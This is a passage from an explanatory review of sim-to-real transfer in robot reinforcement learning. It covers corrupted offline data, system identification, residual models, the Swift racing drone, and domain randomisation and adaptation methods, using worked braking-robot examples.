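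*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust algorithms fail when the corruption affects states or several parts of the data. Xu and Chen improved both IQL and RIQL by replacing only the optimiser, with one that favours network weights where small changes barely affect the loss. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the tests to policies that keep learning after the offline stage, with corruption in 30% of the offline data and 50% of the data collected afterwards.

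*Drift Q-Learning* (June 2026) compared methods on two simulated tasks after replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in the data with random ones, and no method was best throughout. Its own method, DriftQL, did best at every level on a task with a cube. In a maze, an existing method, ReBRAC, did better at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL did better at 40%. The replacements were made during data collection. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the records accurately describe clumsy behaviour, which is an easier problem than false records.

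### Choosing defences

Provenance is a sensible place to start because every later step relies on it. If the log shows which machine, operator, software version and calibration produced each record, an engineer who finds a frozen sensor can trace everything it affected. A digital fingerprint of each file reveals later tampering, but not a fault present from the start. Generated data need their own checks. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare recordings that look safe but lead a world model to generate dangerous training runs.

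Consistency checks compare physically related quantities. A robot that logs a steady 3 m/s for a tenth of a second should have moved 0.3 m. Comparing images with stored positions would have exposed the error Tian and colleagues found in the Wall recordings, where the two disagreed by a factor of two. But if the software calculates position from a faulty speed sensor, position and speed will agree even though both are wrong. These checks also can't show whether an operator labelled a grasp correctly.

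Filtering removes suspicious records, and its main danger is deleting rare events that really happened. Suppose 10,000 records show the robot braking from 4.4 m/s, and in 50 of them it hits a wet patch and goes over the ledge. If each fall loses 1,000 points, the average score is −0.6. A filter that deletes the most extreme 1% of scores removes every fall and raises the average to 4.4, so the policy learns that this speed is safe. Engineers can avoid this by checking outliers against video or repair logs before deleting them. Filters also miss plausible errors. Yang and colleagues kept their adversarial changes to states and actions within one standard deviation, and many of these would probably pass a check for extreme values. *ADG* (2025) repairs partly corrupted datasets with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. This keeps more of the data, but the model could also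 remove a real fall as if it were noise.

With robust losses, the engineer doesn't have to judge each record. But these losses reduce the influence of the 50 real falls as much as they would if the falls were false, and they can't correct a fault that affects most of the data, such as a clock offset.

Checking logged rewards against an independent measurement, such as video, can show whether they are correct when the log alone cannot. In the example with 200 records of action A, if an adversary altered 100 of them, checking five of A's records at random has a 97% chance of finding a false one, compared with 5% for five records from the whole log. Audits should therefore sample rare actions heavily. Random checks across the whole log are still useful for estimating ε, which Zhang and colleagues' algorithm requires when coverage is partial. The second measurement must not share the first one's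 faults, since two cameras with the same blocked view can both record the wrong outcome.

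## Correcting the simulator with real measurements

Once engineers can trust their records, they can use the data to correct the simulator. If the equations are right but a parameter is wrong, they can estimate its value. If the simulator leaves out an effect, they can learn a correction from the data. Even if the simulator is still poor after these corrections, it may be good enough to teach a robot to gather useful experience in the real world.

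### System identification

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters, such as friction or delay, from real measurements. Let f(s, a; θ) be the next state that the simulator predicts when its parameters have the values θ. The least-squares estimate is the θ that minimises

Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ; θ)‖²

where the states and actions come from real runs. If the simulator gives a probability for each next state, engineers can instead choose the θ that makes the recorded states most likely, by maximising

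Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ)

The two estimates agree if the prediction errors are independent and Gaussian with the same spread in every dimension. If some sensors are noisier than others, the likelihood gives their readings less weight.

Suppose an engineer brakes the robot from 1, 2 and 3 m/s on the real floor and measures stopping distances of 0.11, 0.40 and 0.93 m. Fitting the formula v²/(2μg) to these distances by least squares gives μ = 0.496, close to the true 0.5. The run at 3 m/s has 83% of the weight in the fit, because a change in friction affects the stopping distance most at high speed.

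The same approach works for delays and control rates, which Aljalbout and colleagues say engineers commonly estimate along with the physical parameters. They also describe a recent trend towards repeating the process, in which engineers train a policy, run it on the real robot, refit the simulator to the new recordings and retrain. This helps because a new policy may reach states that the earlier recordings didn't cover. Fitting parameters is the obvious method to try first when the simulator has the right equations, since it needs little data and the result is a number that an engineer can check.

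### When several simulators fit the same data

A good fit doesn't prove the parameters are right. In the blog post *Reticulating Splines*, Ben Recht points out that this problem is especially bad when a controller is running during the measurements, as it nearly always is on an expensive robot.

For example, let x be a robot's distance from the line it should follow and u its steering command, and suppose that the next distance is ax + bu. If the controller always commands u = −kx, the next distance is

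(a − bk)x

so the recordings reveal a − bk but neither a nor b. With k = 0.8, a simulator with a = 1.1 and b = 0.5 predicts that the distance shrinks to 70% at each step. A simulator with a = 1.5 and b = 1 predicts exactly the same. Now suppose that training produces a more aggressive policy with k = 3. In one simulator the distance shrinks to 40% at each step, while in the other it grows by half, with the robot swinging from side to side. No amount of data from the old controller would show which prediction is correct.

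Engineers can tell the two simulators apart by adding small known disturbances to the commands, because the robot's response to a disturbance depends on b alone. This requires access to the commands and a robot that can tolerate the disturbances. Recordings under varied conditions also help. The braking robot's friction and delay, for example, had different effects at different speeds. If several parameter sets still fit the data, engineers can train the policy on all of them.

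### Why the braking robot also needs a margin

At the true friction of 0.5, the best speed is 4.43 m/s. This leaves the robot no margin when braking, so any overestimate of friction sends it over the ledge. The average of 100 skid tests overestimates friction half the time, so if the engineer relies on it, the robot's average score is about 2.2. If the engineer subtracts 0.02 from the estimate, the speed falls by 2% to about 4.34 m/s, but the robot goes over in only about 2% of cases and its average score nearly doubles.

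With more tests, the engineer could use a smaller margin, but only if the friction is the same everywhere. If it varies between 0.45 and 0.55 across the floor, the robot has to stay below 4.20 m/s to be safe, no matter how precisely the engineer knows the average. Retraining in the corrected simulator won't provide this margin.

### Learned residual models

No value of μ can represent a simulator's missing airflow or a bending joint. A residual model leaves the simulator in place and learns the difference between its predictions and reality. It can correct the simulator's output,

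s′ = f(s, a) + g(s, a)

or its input,

s′ = f(s, a + h(s, a))

where g and h are functions learned from real recordings, often neural networks. To learn g, the engineer starts the simulator from each recorded state, applies the recorded action, and fits g to the errors in the predicted next states. To learn h, the engineer looks for the altered action that would have made the simulator produce the recorded next state.

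An input correction keeps the simulated motion within the simulator's physics. Weaker braking commands can imitate a slippery floor, but an input correction can't reproduce an effect that no command causes, such as a sideways slide in a robot that can only brake. An output correction can add the slide, but it can also put a wheel inside the floor. Aljalbout and colleagues describe output corrections for contact, air forces on fast drones, and a soft pneumatic arm. They also describe work by Christiano and colleagues, who left the simulator unchanged and learned which real action would produce the motion that the simulated action was meant to produce.

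Residual models are unreliable outside their data. Suppose a simulator omits air drag, which slows a drone by 2 m/s² at 10 m/s and by 8 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the recordings stop at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, a model that copies the nearest recorded examples still corrects by only 2 m/s². A Gaussian process typically returns towards no correction far from its data, and a neural network may predict almost anything. The first two corrections are too small, and the neural network's may be too. When the correction is too small, the simulated drone accelerates too easily, and training then favours the speeds at which the correction is wrong. Engineers therefore have to keep the retrained policy within the range of the recordings or collect new ones when it leaves that range.

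### The champion drone racer

The best-known success of residual models is Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest race time by half a second.

Swift's simulator already modeled the battery's falling voltage and predicted the low-level controller's motor commands to within 1%. The researchers had also fitted its aerodynamic forces to real flights. They trained a first policy in this simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Then they flew the policy around the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded the drone's exact position with a motion-capture system.

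From these flights they built two kinds of residual model:

- For perception, Gaussian processes modelled the errors in the drone's own estimates of its position, velocity and orientation. These errors varied from flight to flight, so the simulator drew a new random error path each time. The paths were consistent over time, unlike the independent noise in many simulators.
- For dynamics, the model averaged the unexplained acceleration in the five most similar recorded moments, out of 800 to 1,000. These errors were largely repeatable, so a single prediction was enough.

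The researchers produced the racing policy by training for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, without randomising the drone's dynamics. When they repeated the cycle of flying, refitting and retraining, the lap time in simulation changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction had captured nearly all the benefit.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran simulations comparing Swift with a policy trained on randomised dynamics and observations, a policy trained without corrections, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. With realistic air forces or sensor errors, only Swift could finish a lap. Swift had an advantage because the test errors came from the same kind of model that it had trained on. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, and in a further test they gave the other methods the same model of sensor errors. All three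 improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

Swift's corrections were specific to one track, and its vision system could fail if the track looked different than it had in training, for example because the lighting had changed. Swift also had no training in recovering from crashes, which the human pilots could often do.

Autonomous drones in the next major contest lacked some of Swift's advantages. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that they raced human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, in a hall without motion tracking. Nobody could therefore measure perception errors there as Swift's developers had. Each drone had only one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). *SkyDreamer* (2025) credits Bahnam and colleagues with the first champion-level victory in a competition organised by outsiders.

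### Reconstructed scenes and mixed data

Measurements can also replace the simulator's hand-built scenery. Real-to-sim methods reconstruct the shapes of a room and its objects from photographs from several angles, and some estimate an object's whole shape from a single image. Other methods use the photographs to render realistic views from new camera positions. These methods suit robots that mainly struggle to recognise or reach things in a particular place.

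Photographs show less about how objects behave than about how they look. A picture of a closed cupboard may not show whether the door slides or swings, and joints are hard to infer if nobody moves them during recording. Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods using large pretrained models to infer joints from images and video still leave a considerable gap. Mass and friction are also hard to infer, so a reconstructed scene can look right and still need system identification before a robot pushes anything in it.

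Developers can train on real and simulated data together instead of correcting the simulator, but the proportions matter. With 50 real trajectories and 5,000 simulated ones, random sampling draws a real one only about 1% of the time. If half of each training batch is real, each real trajectory appears 100 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy may memorise quirks of those 50 runs. Some methods also penalise simulated experience where it conflicts with the real dynamics.

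Aljalbout and colleagues cite several successes from training on a mix of simulated and real data, including work by Torne and colleagues in which it did better than training on simulated data alone. However, Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found minimal benefit from simulated data once a robot is learning in the real world, because the data can bias the policy towards worse solutions. In their own 2025 experiments, they obtained larger gains by using the simulator to guide the robot's practice in the real world.

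### Does more detail help?

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) tested the intuition that a more detailed simulator gives better transfer. The robot Spot had to find its way to a given point in an unfamiliar building using a depth camera and no map.

Their policy chose a walking speed and direction once a second. The simple simulator moved the robot straight to the resulting position, without simulating its legs. The detailed simulators, built on two platforms called Habitat and iGibson, calculated joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second. The researchers trained three policies in each and ran each policy on the same five routes through a real office lobby, giving 15 runs per simulator:

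| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Habitat) | 93.3% | 100% |
| Detailed (iGibson) | 20.0% | 67.7% |
| Detailed (Habitat) | 60.0% | 40.0% |

(Ten successes in 15 runs would be 66.7%, so the reported 67.7% is probably an error.) The simulated scores also ranked the two detailed simulators in the wrong order.

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. First, the simple simulator ran much faster. In a comparison using another robot, the A1, it provided about 500 million steps of experience in less than half the time the detailed simulator took to provide 50 million. Second, policies overfitted to the detailed physics. An A1 policy trained in detailed Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of runs there but only 22.3% in detailed iGibson, although both platforms use the same physics engine.

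The result is narrower than the title suggests. Spot's manufacturer does not publish its walking controller, so the detailed simulators used a different one, and the simulated robot did not behave like the real Spot. The real controller also handled balance and footsteps, so the policy did not have to learn them. The test included only 15 runs on five routes in one lobby. The researchers themselves consider detailed simulation essential for dexterous manipulation and for learning to walk.

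They also improved the simple simulator by recording 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded and the speeds Spot reached, then adding random errors of this kind to training. The success rate stayed at 100%, and a score for taking short paths rose from 83.2 to as much as 88.8 out of 100. This small addition helped, although a full simulation of the legs had not.

Recht argues that nobody can say in advance how accurate a simulator has to be. It must be "perfect in exactly the right places", but engineers usually can't know where those are. For example, suppose a robot changes its position by u at each step, and a second robot does the same one step late. Given the same list of commands, they follow the same path one step apart, so an engineer who compared recorded paths might dismiss the delay as trivial. But if both correct their position with u = −1.5x, where x is the deviation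 from the target, the first robot's deviation halves at every step, while the second's grows by about 22% per step.

This is also a reason to judge a simulator by the policies it produces. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which Guzman and colleagues chose simulator parameters by how well the resulting controller performed, which worked better than using the parameters most likely given the data. The drawback is that every comparison requires a trial of the controller, while fitting the parameters to recordings requires none.

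A detailed simulator is most justified when success depends on contact forces. A navigation policy can issue walking commands without dealing with the details of each footstep, but a robot hammering a nail into a board has to deal with the friction between them. Even then, more detail may not be available. Yin and colleagues tried two system identification methods and several methods based on randomised simulators on their real manipulation tasks, and all transferred poorly. They conclude that no parameter settings would have made the simulator match the real contacts.

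### Learning to explore in a poor simulator

A robot that can't learn a task in a simulator may still learn there how to practise it. Pushing a puck to the edge of a table without knocking it off requires precise movements, but touching the puck and moving it in various directions does not. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this difference on a real robot arm in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*.

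They trained 15 policies in simulation, rewarding each for progress on the task and for behaving in a way that a separate network could distinguish from the others. On the real arm, these policies pushed the puck in different ways, and a new policy learned from the results. The new policy solved the task in all six runs. In the usual approach, the policy with the best simulated score continued to train on the real arm using its own experience. It failed in all six runs because it rarely moved the puck in ways that would have helped it improve.

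A puzzle from the same paper shows how large the advantage can be. A robot chooses between two actions at each step, and must choose action 1 for 19 steps in a row to reach the only state where the simulator is wrong. The policy that performs best in the simulator always chooses action 2, so it never discovers the error. Random choices would reach that state about once in 524,000 attempts. A policy trained in the simulator to visit every state gets there at once, since the simulator is correct up to that point.

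Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration can require exponentially fewer real trials, but their general guarantee holds only for a very accurate simulator. For a task with 10 steps, 4 actions and 10 features, the simulator's error in the transition probabilities must be below about one in four million. By the simulation lemma, directly transferring the best simulated policy would then lose at most 0.00005 points out of 10, so exploration could improve on it by almost nothing. The puck experiment is better evidence for using the method with a poor simulator, though it covers only one simple task.

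Yin and colleagues also build the values learned in simulation into the reward for real practice. If V(s) is the simulated policy's expected return from state s, they replace the reward r with

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

so the robot earns more for reaching states from which the simulated policy would do well. It learns from real experience which actions get it there. This can work even when the simulator is wrong about the effect of each action. If a real joint has extra friction, for example, the robot can push harder and still make the movement it learned in simulation. It works less well if the simulator gives high values to states that lead nowhere in reality.

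With this method, the robot reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of real practice, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours. It also learned to push a towel and a soft ball after training with a rigid puck in simulation. But tuning the system for the real robot took a lot of time, and the method relied on measured object positions instead of raw camera images. Like any method that uses real practice, it suits only tasks in which failed attempts do little harm.

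## Training across many simulated worlds

Some errors remain even in a well-fitted simulator. Friction may vary across a floor, and several parameter settings may explain the same recordings equally well. Engineers can train a policy on many settings instead of one, in the hope that it will also cope with the real world. But the best behaviour differs between settings, so the engineers have to decide how to judge performance across all of them.

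### Three objectives

Let J(π, M) be the return of policy π in simulator M. Domain randomisation draws a new simulator for each episode, usually by picking its parameters at random from chosen ranges, and looks for the policy with the best average return:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, M) ]

Worst-case training looks for the policy whose return is highest in the least favourable simulator of a stated set U:

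maximise over π: min J(π, M), with the minimum taken over all M in U

Adaptation usually keeps the average objective but gives the policy a memory, so that each action can depend on everything observed so far:

aₜ = π(z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, zₜ)

The memory lets the policy behave differently in different worlds, but its average return can't exceed E[max J(π, M)], the average return from knowing each episode's world in advance and using the best policy for it.

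*Sequential Dexterity* (2023), which studies tasks that chain several robot-hand skills, varied its training simulations over typical ranges. It multiplied the robot's mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and its friction by 0.7 to 1.3, changed object sizes by up to 5% either way, and added noise to observations and actions.

### The braking robot on an unknown floor

Suppose the engineer knows only that the floor's friction lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. A robot braking from speed v stops within 2 m if μ is at least v²/(4g). At speeds where it stops on some floors but not on others, its average score is

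v × (0.9 − v²/(4g)) / 0.8

This is highest when v² = 1.2g, which gives 3.43 m/s. At that speed the robot needs a friction of at least 0.3, so it goes over the ledge in a quarter of the sampled worlds. The worst-case objective looks only at the most slippery floor, where the fastest safe speed is 1.98 m/s. A robot that could measure the friction exactly before choosing its speed would do best on every floor:

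| Objective | Speed (m/s) | Worlds in which the robot stops | Average score | Score on the real floor (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 3.43 | 75% | 2.57 | 3.43 |
| Best worst case | 1.98 | 100% | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Exact measurement first | 1.98 to 5.94 | 100% | 4.29 | 4.43 |

Maximizing the average score allows some falls, because a fall loses only that run's score. If the engineer subtracted 6 points for each fall, maximizing the average would also give a speed of 1.98 m/s. How much risk the robot takes therefore depends on the reward as well as on the range of floors.

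The worst-case objective makes the robot drive more slowly to protect it from a floor that isn't there, which loses 2.45 of the 4.43 available points on the real floor. A compromise is to maximise the average over only the worst part of the sampled worlds, as Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) did in *EPOpt*. With an average over the worst half, the braking robot drives at 2.56 m/s and goes over in about 8% of worlds.

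To adapt, a robot must take measurements, and it needs somewhere safe to take them. Suppose one skid test has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the robot subtracts two standard deviations from the result as a safety margin. On the real floor it will typically use a friction of 0.3 and drive at 3.43 m/s, no faster than the robot that measured nothing, though its chance of going over the ledge is only about 2%. After 100 tests it could drive at the 4.34 m/s worked out earlier, if the floor near the ledge is like the floor where it practised.

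### The worst case in longer tasks

The braking robot makes one decision, so its worst case is easy to find. For tasks with many steps, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) give the standard treatment. For each state s and action a, the engineer states a set P(s, a) of probability distributions that might govern the next state. The best guaranteed return then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

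V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over T in P(s, a) of Σ T(s′) V(s′) ]

For each action, the inner minimum picks the distribution with the lowest expected future return, and the outer maximum then picks the action with the highest resulting value. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95, and otherwise to a fall worth nothing, the inner minimum is 8. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

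The equation is valid if the set of possible worlds is rectangular, meaning that the distribution for each state and action can take any value in its set, regardless of the distributions for other states and actions. The worst case for the whole task then separates into a worst case for each step. Without this or a similar structure, finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally intractable in general.

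Rectangularity leads to excess caution when one unknown affects many steps. Suppose a robot accelerates for 1 m and then brakes, both as hard as its grip allows. More friction lets it reach a higher speed but also helps it stop. These effects cancel, so the robot needs 1 m to stop whatever the friction is, as long as it stays the same throughout. A rectangular set lets the friction be 0.9 while the robot accelerates and 0.1 while it brakes, so the robot could need 9 m. To guarantee a stop within 1 m, it could accelerate over only 11 cm. This limit protects against friction that drops just as the robot starts braking, even if the engineer only meant that the friction was fixed but unknown.

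Large simulators rarely permit an exact solution. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second network, the adversary, to find bad cases. It applied limited forces to a simulated robot and was rewarded whenever the robot lost reward. The researchers alternated between training the robot's policy and training the adversary. The resulting policies tolerated changes in mass and friction better than policies trained without an adversary, but all the tests took place in simulation. The method also lacks the guarantee that an exact solution provides, because the adversary may miss the worst case. The engineer still has to set a limit on the forces that is high enough to improve the policy but not so high that the robot may never learn to walk.

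### When randomisation works in theory

Chen and colleagues ask how much return a policy loses by training on many simulators instead of on the real world. They treat domain randomisation as a latent Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, one of M simulators is selected at random, and the policy sees the states but not which simulator was selected. They assume that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across the simulators.

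Their central step is short. Suppose that some policy, not necessarily the trained one, loses at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses over all M simulators therefore add up to at most MC. Since no loss is negative, the loss in any one of them, including the one that matches the real world, is at most

MC

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If every two simulators clearly differ in at least one situation, a policy can visit those situations, discard the simulators that don't match what happens, and then act optimally in the one that remains. The search takes few steps compared with a long episode, so the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode's length H. Fickinger and colleagues later reduced this growth from the cube of the logarithm to the logarithm itself. If some simulators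 are nearly identical, Chen and colleagues obtain a loss of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D is the largest number of steps that it takes, on average, to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The loss per step then shrinks as the episode gets longer. They also prove that in the hardest cases every policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

Memory is essential to this result. Suppose a robot must follow a line, and its steering is reversed in half the simulators. A policy without memory must respond to each position the same way in every simulator, so in at least one kind it will often steer away from the line. A policy with memory can turn the wheel once, see which way the robot moves and steer correctly from then on, and in a long episode that one test barely affects its overall performance.

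The result depends on strong assumptions. One of the simulators must match the real world, so the theory doesn't cover effects that every simulator leaves out. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, which it can't do if it has gone over a ledge. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The bound is also loose. With ten simulators, D = 10 and an unstated constant taken as 1, the bound falls below H only in episodes of more than about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 decisions a second. The theory is more useful for explaining why memory and recoverable mistakes matter than for predicting a robot's score.

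Real parameters usually vary continuously, which gives infinitely many simulators. The theorem then holds only if returns change smoothly near the real world, and the main term of its bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. If "close" means a friction between 0.48 and 0.52, a draw from the range 0.1 to 0.9 is close 5% of the time. With ten such parameters drawn independently, all of them are close about once in ten trillion draws. A policy may still do well after training on worlds that aren't close in every respect, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

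### Fitting the ranges to records

Engineers can make suitable draws more likely by using real data to choose the ranges. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method called offline domain randomisation. It fits a bell-shaped distribution p over the parameters θ by maximising the likelihood of recorded transitions:

Σ log E[ T(s′ | s, a; θ) ], with θ drawn from p

The engineer then trains a policy on simulators drawn from p. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions that let a fitted parameter converge on its true value, p eventually puts more than half its weight within any distance of the true parameters, however small. If the records can't be used to tell some settings apart, p converges on the set of distributions that explain the records equally well, and nothing determines which of them the fit will produce. The two steering models that behaved identically under the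 old controller would cause this problem.

These theorems are about the fitted distribution and don't bound the loss of the policy trained on it. As the braking robot's records accumulate, p narrows to a friction of exactly 0.5, and training on it gives a speed of 4.43 m/s with no margin. A small dataset can also produce a narrow fit. With a single skid test, the likelihood is highest when p puts all its weight on the measured value, even if that value is wrong. The width of p therefore doesn't measure how little the engineer knows, and someone still has to widen it.

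A moderate range of friction values can work well. If the engineer draws friction from 0.4 to 0.6, the average and worst-case objectives both give 3.96 m/s, which is much closer to the best real speed than either result from the wide range.

### From minimal simulations to a robot hand

Researchers varied their simulators at random long before deep reinforcement learning. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, simulated only the interactions that a task required and varied them slightly from trial to trial. He varied everything else so much that a controller couldn't succeed by relying on it. He tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small wheeled robot had to remember which side a light had been on and turn that way at a junction. In the second, a robot with a camera had to tell a triangle from a square under very uneven lighting. Controllers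 that were reliable in these crude simulations also worked on the real robots. But Jakobi had to decide which interactions mattered, and the method offers no protection if the real interactions fall outside the range covered in training.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) applied the idea to a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. OpenAI's researchers trained one network to turn a block to requested orientations and another to estimate the block's position from camera images. Both learned from simulations with randomised physics or appearance. To find out which variations mattered, the researchers trained further policies with some of them removed. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, with motion capture tracking the block, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or had completed 50 rotations:

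| Training | Median rotations in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomisations, with memory | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Without varied physics, such as friction and mass | 2 |
| Without stand-ins for unmodelled effects, such as random pushes | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |
| All randomisations, without memory | 3 |

The results varied widely, with the best policy's ten trials ranging from 1 to 50 rotations. Still, removing varied physics, random disturbances or memory greatly reduced performance. The policy also appeared to use its memory to identify the block it was holding. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from the network's internal state, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

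The simulator left out some real effects. Tendons move the real hand's joints, but the simulator applied torques to them directly. It also treated soft contacts as rigid. The policy partly coped with these differences. With a ball, however, it managed only a few rotations in a row on the real hand. The researchers suspected this was because they hadn't randomised any property related to rolling.

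A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-chosen ranges with automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulator. The algorithm regularly tests the policy with one parameter set to the edge of its current range, widens that range if the policy does well, and narrows it if the policy does badly. After months of training, the hand completed all 43 moves needed for a difficult scramble in two of ten trials, and at least half of them in six. It averaged 26.8 moves. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8, but it had much less training. With less training, a policy using automatic ranges averaged 3.8.

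Akkaya and colleagues also tested disturbances absent from training, such as a rubber glove on the hand, two fingers tied together and pushes with a toy giraffe. The hand could often continue, though less well than usual. The researchers report signs that the policies with memory had learned to adapt during a run. In simulation, a policy slowed down when they changed the physics or erased its memory, then recovered its speed after more moves.

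Automatically set ranges remain in use. *AnyViewDex* (2026) describes a robot-hand task in which the ranges of the physics parameters widen over 50 levels of difficulty. With this method, engineers don't have to choose the width of each range, but they still have to choose which parameters to vary.

### Adaptation in legged robots

The robot hand had to learn to act and to identify its world at the same time. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, separated the two tasks for a four-legged robot:

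1. In simulation, a network compresses the true friction, payload, motor strength and other properties into eight numbers. The policy learns to walk with these numbers as an extra input.
2. Another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands, which a real robot can record.
3. On the real robot, this network updates its estimate about ten times a second while the policy chooses 100 actions a second.

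In simulated tests that went somewhat beyond the training ranges, the adaptive robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the same varied worlds without an estimate of their properties succeeded in 62.4%, and one given the true properties succeeded in 76.2%. A version that tried to estimate the physical parameters directly succeeded in 56.5%. This may be because several combinations of parameters have the same effect on walking, so the robot needs to know only the effect.

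Simulated training included uneven ground but no stairs, vegetation or ground that gave way. Yet the real robot completed every trial on sand, in mud and through tall grass. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail. The new surfaces presumably disturbed the robot's movements much as some of the simulated variations did, such as low friction or a weak motor. The method can't be expected to handle an effect that resembles none of those variations, or one that makes the robot fall before it has half a second of evidence.

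### Large-scale variation without real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026) tests how well varied simulation can prepare a policy for general household manipulation. Its policy, MolmoBot, learned by imitating 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, which scripted planners produced in about 94,000 indoor environments. The developers varied lighting, textures, friction, inertia, joint damping, object positions and cameras. They also disturbed the planners' actions and kept episodes in which the planner failed and retried, so the data included recoveries from mistakes. The policy started from a vision-language model trained on images and text, but none of its training data came from a real robot.

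Each policy had 120 trials on a real robot arm in four rooms, with tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of trials, compared with 39.2% for π₀.₅, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. A policy with the same architecture as the older π₀, but trained only on the simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 46.7%, compared with 9.2% for π₀. This second comparison isolates the effect of the data better because the two policies share an architecture.

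Camera placement explains part of MolmoBot's lead. The rival policies had trained mostly on views from over the robot's shoulder, while MolmoBot's training data included cameras all around the workspace. In the kitchen, where the camera was in the position most common in the rivals' training data, MolmoBot succeeded in 70.0% of trials and π₀.₅ in 63.3%, a difference of two trials out of 30. Varied training may therefore have helped most with camera positions that were rare in the rivals' real-world data.

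Opening doors was harder. A policy specialised in doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials. On a real robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults disrupted five trials. Despite its size, the training dataset had few doors with handles on the right, and this gap hurt the robot's performance. On the two test doors with right-side handles, it grasped the handle in only one of six trials, compared with all three trials on the other door.

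More variety didn't always help. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, increasing the number of object types from 10 to 100 improved picking in simulation, but real performance soon levelled off. Adding more environments made little difference in simulation or on the real robot. Adding demonstrations helped, especially on the real robot. *MolmoB0T* suggests that varied shapes and interactions matter more for picking than varied scenery, and that the pretrained vision component may already handle unfamiliar scenes. However, each of these real tests had only 30 trials, and even the smaller datasets contained many different rooms. The paper acknowledges that reliable deployment may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

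### What the ranges leave out

People choose the parameters and usually the ranges, and every objective depends on those choices. Suppose an engineer tests several dry floors and draws friction from 0.6 to 0.9. Optimising either the average or the worst case then gives a speed of 4.85 m/s, and the robot goes over the ledge on the real floor. The worst-case guarantee was valid for floors within the range, but the real floor was outside it. The ranges also differ widely between papers. *Sequential Dexterity* scaled masses by up to 50%, while some tasks in *AnyViewDex* varied joint properties, object sizes and colours by only about 10%. Either choice may suit its robot, but a percentage alone doesn't show whether the real value lies inside the range.

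Effects that the simulator has no parameter for are harder to deal with. Suppose the real brakes take 0.1 s to respond and no simulator includes the delay. On a floor with a friction of 0.1, the worst-case robot travels 20 cm too far and goes over the ledge, despite its guarantee. The robot that measured the friction exactly and chose 4.43 m/s also goes over on the real floor. But the robot trained for the best average still stops there, after 1.54 m, because the wide friction range made it drive slowly enough to stop in time despite the delay. Varying one property can therefore protect against an error in another, if both call for the same change in behaviour. The random pushes in the robot-hand experiment worked in this way. Varying colours would not have given the same protection against the ball's rolling.

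Engineers may respond by widening every range, but this has its own drawbacks. A policy without memory has to compromise between more worlds and becomes slower or more cautious. Training also takes longer. OpenAI estimated that a policy for its robot hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomisation. A policy with memory can compromise less, but it still needs the extra experience. The drone racer Swift's developers avoided much of this extra training by measuring one drone on one track. A robot that has to work on thousands of different floors can't rely on that approach.

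### When less noise in training helps

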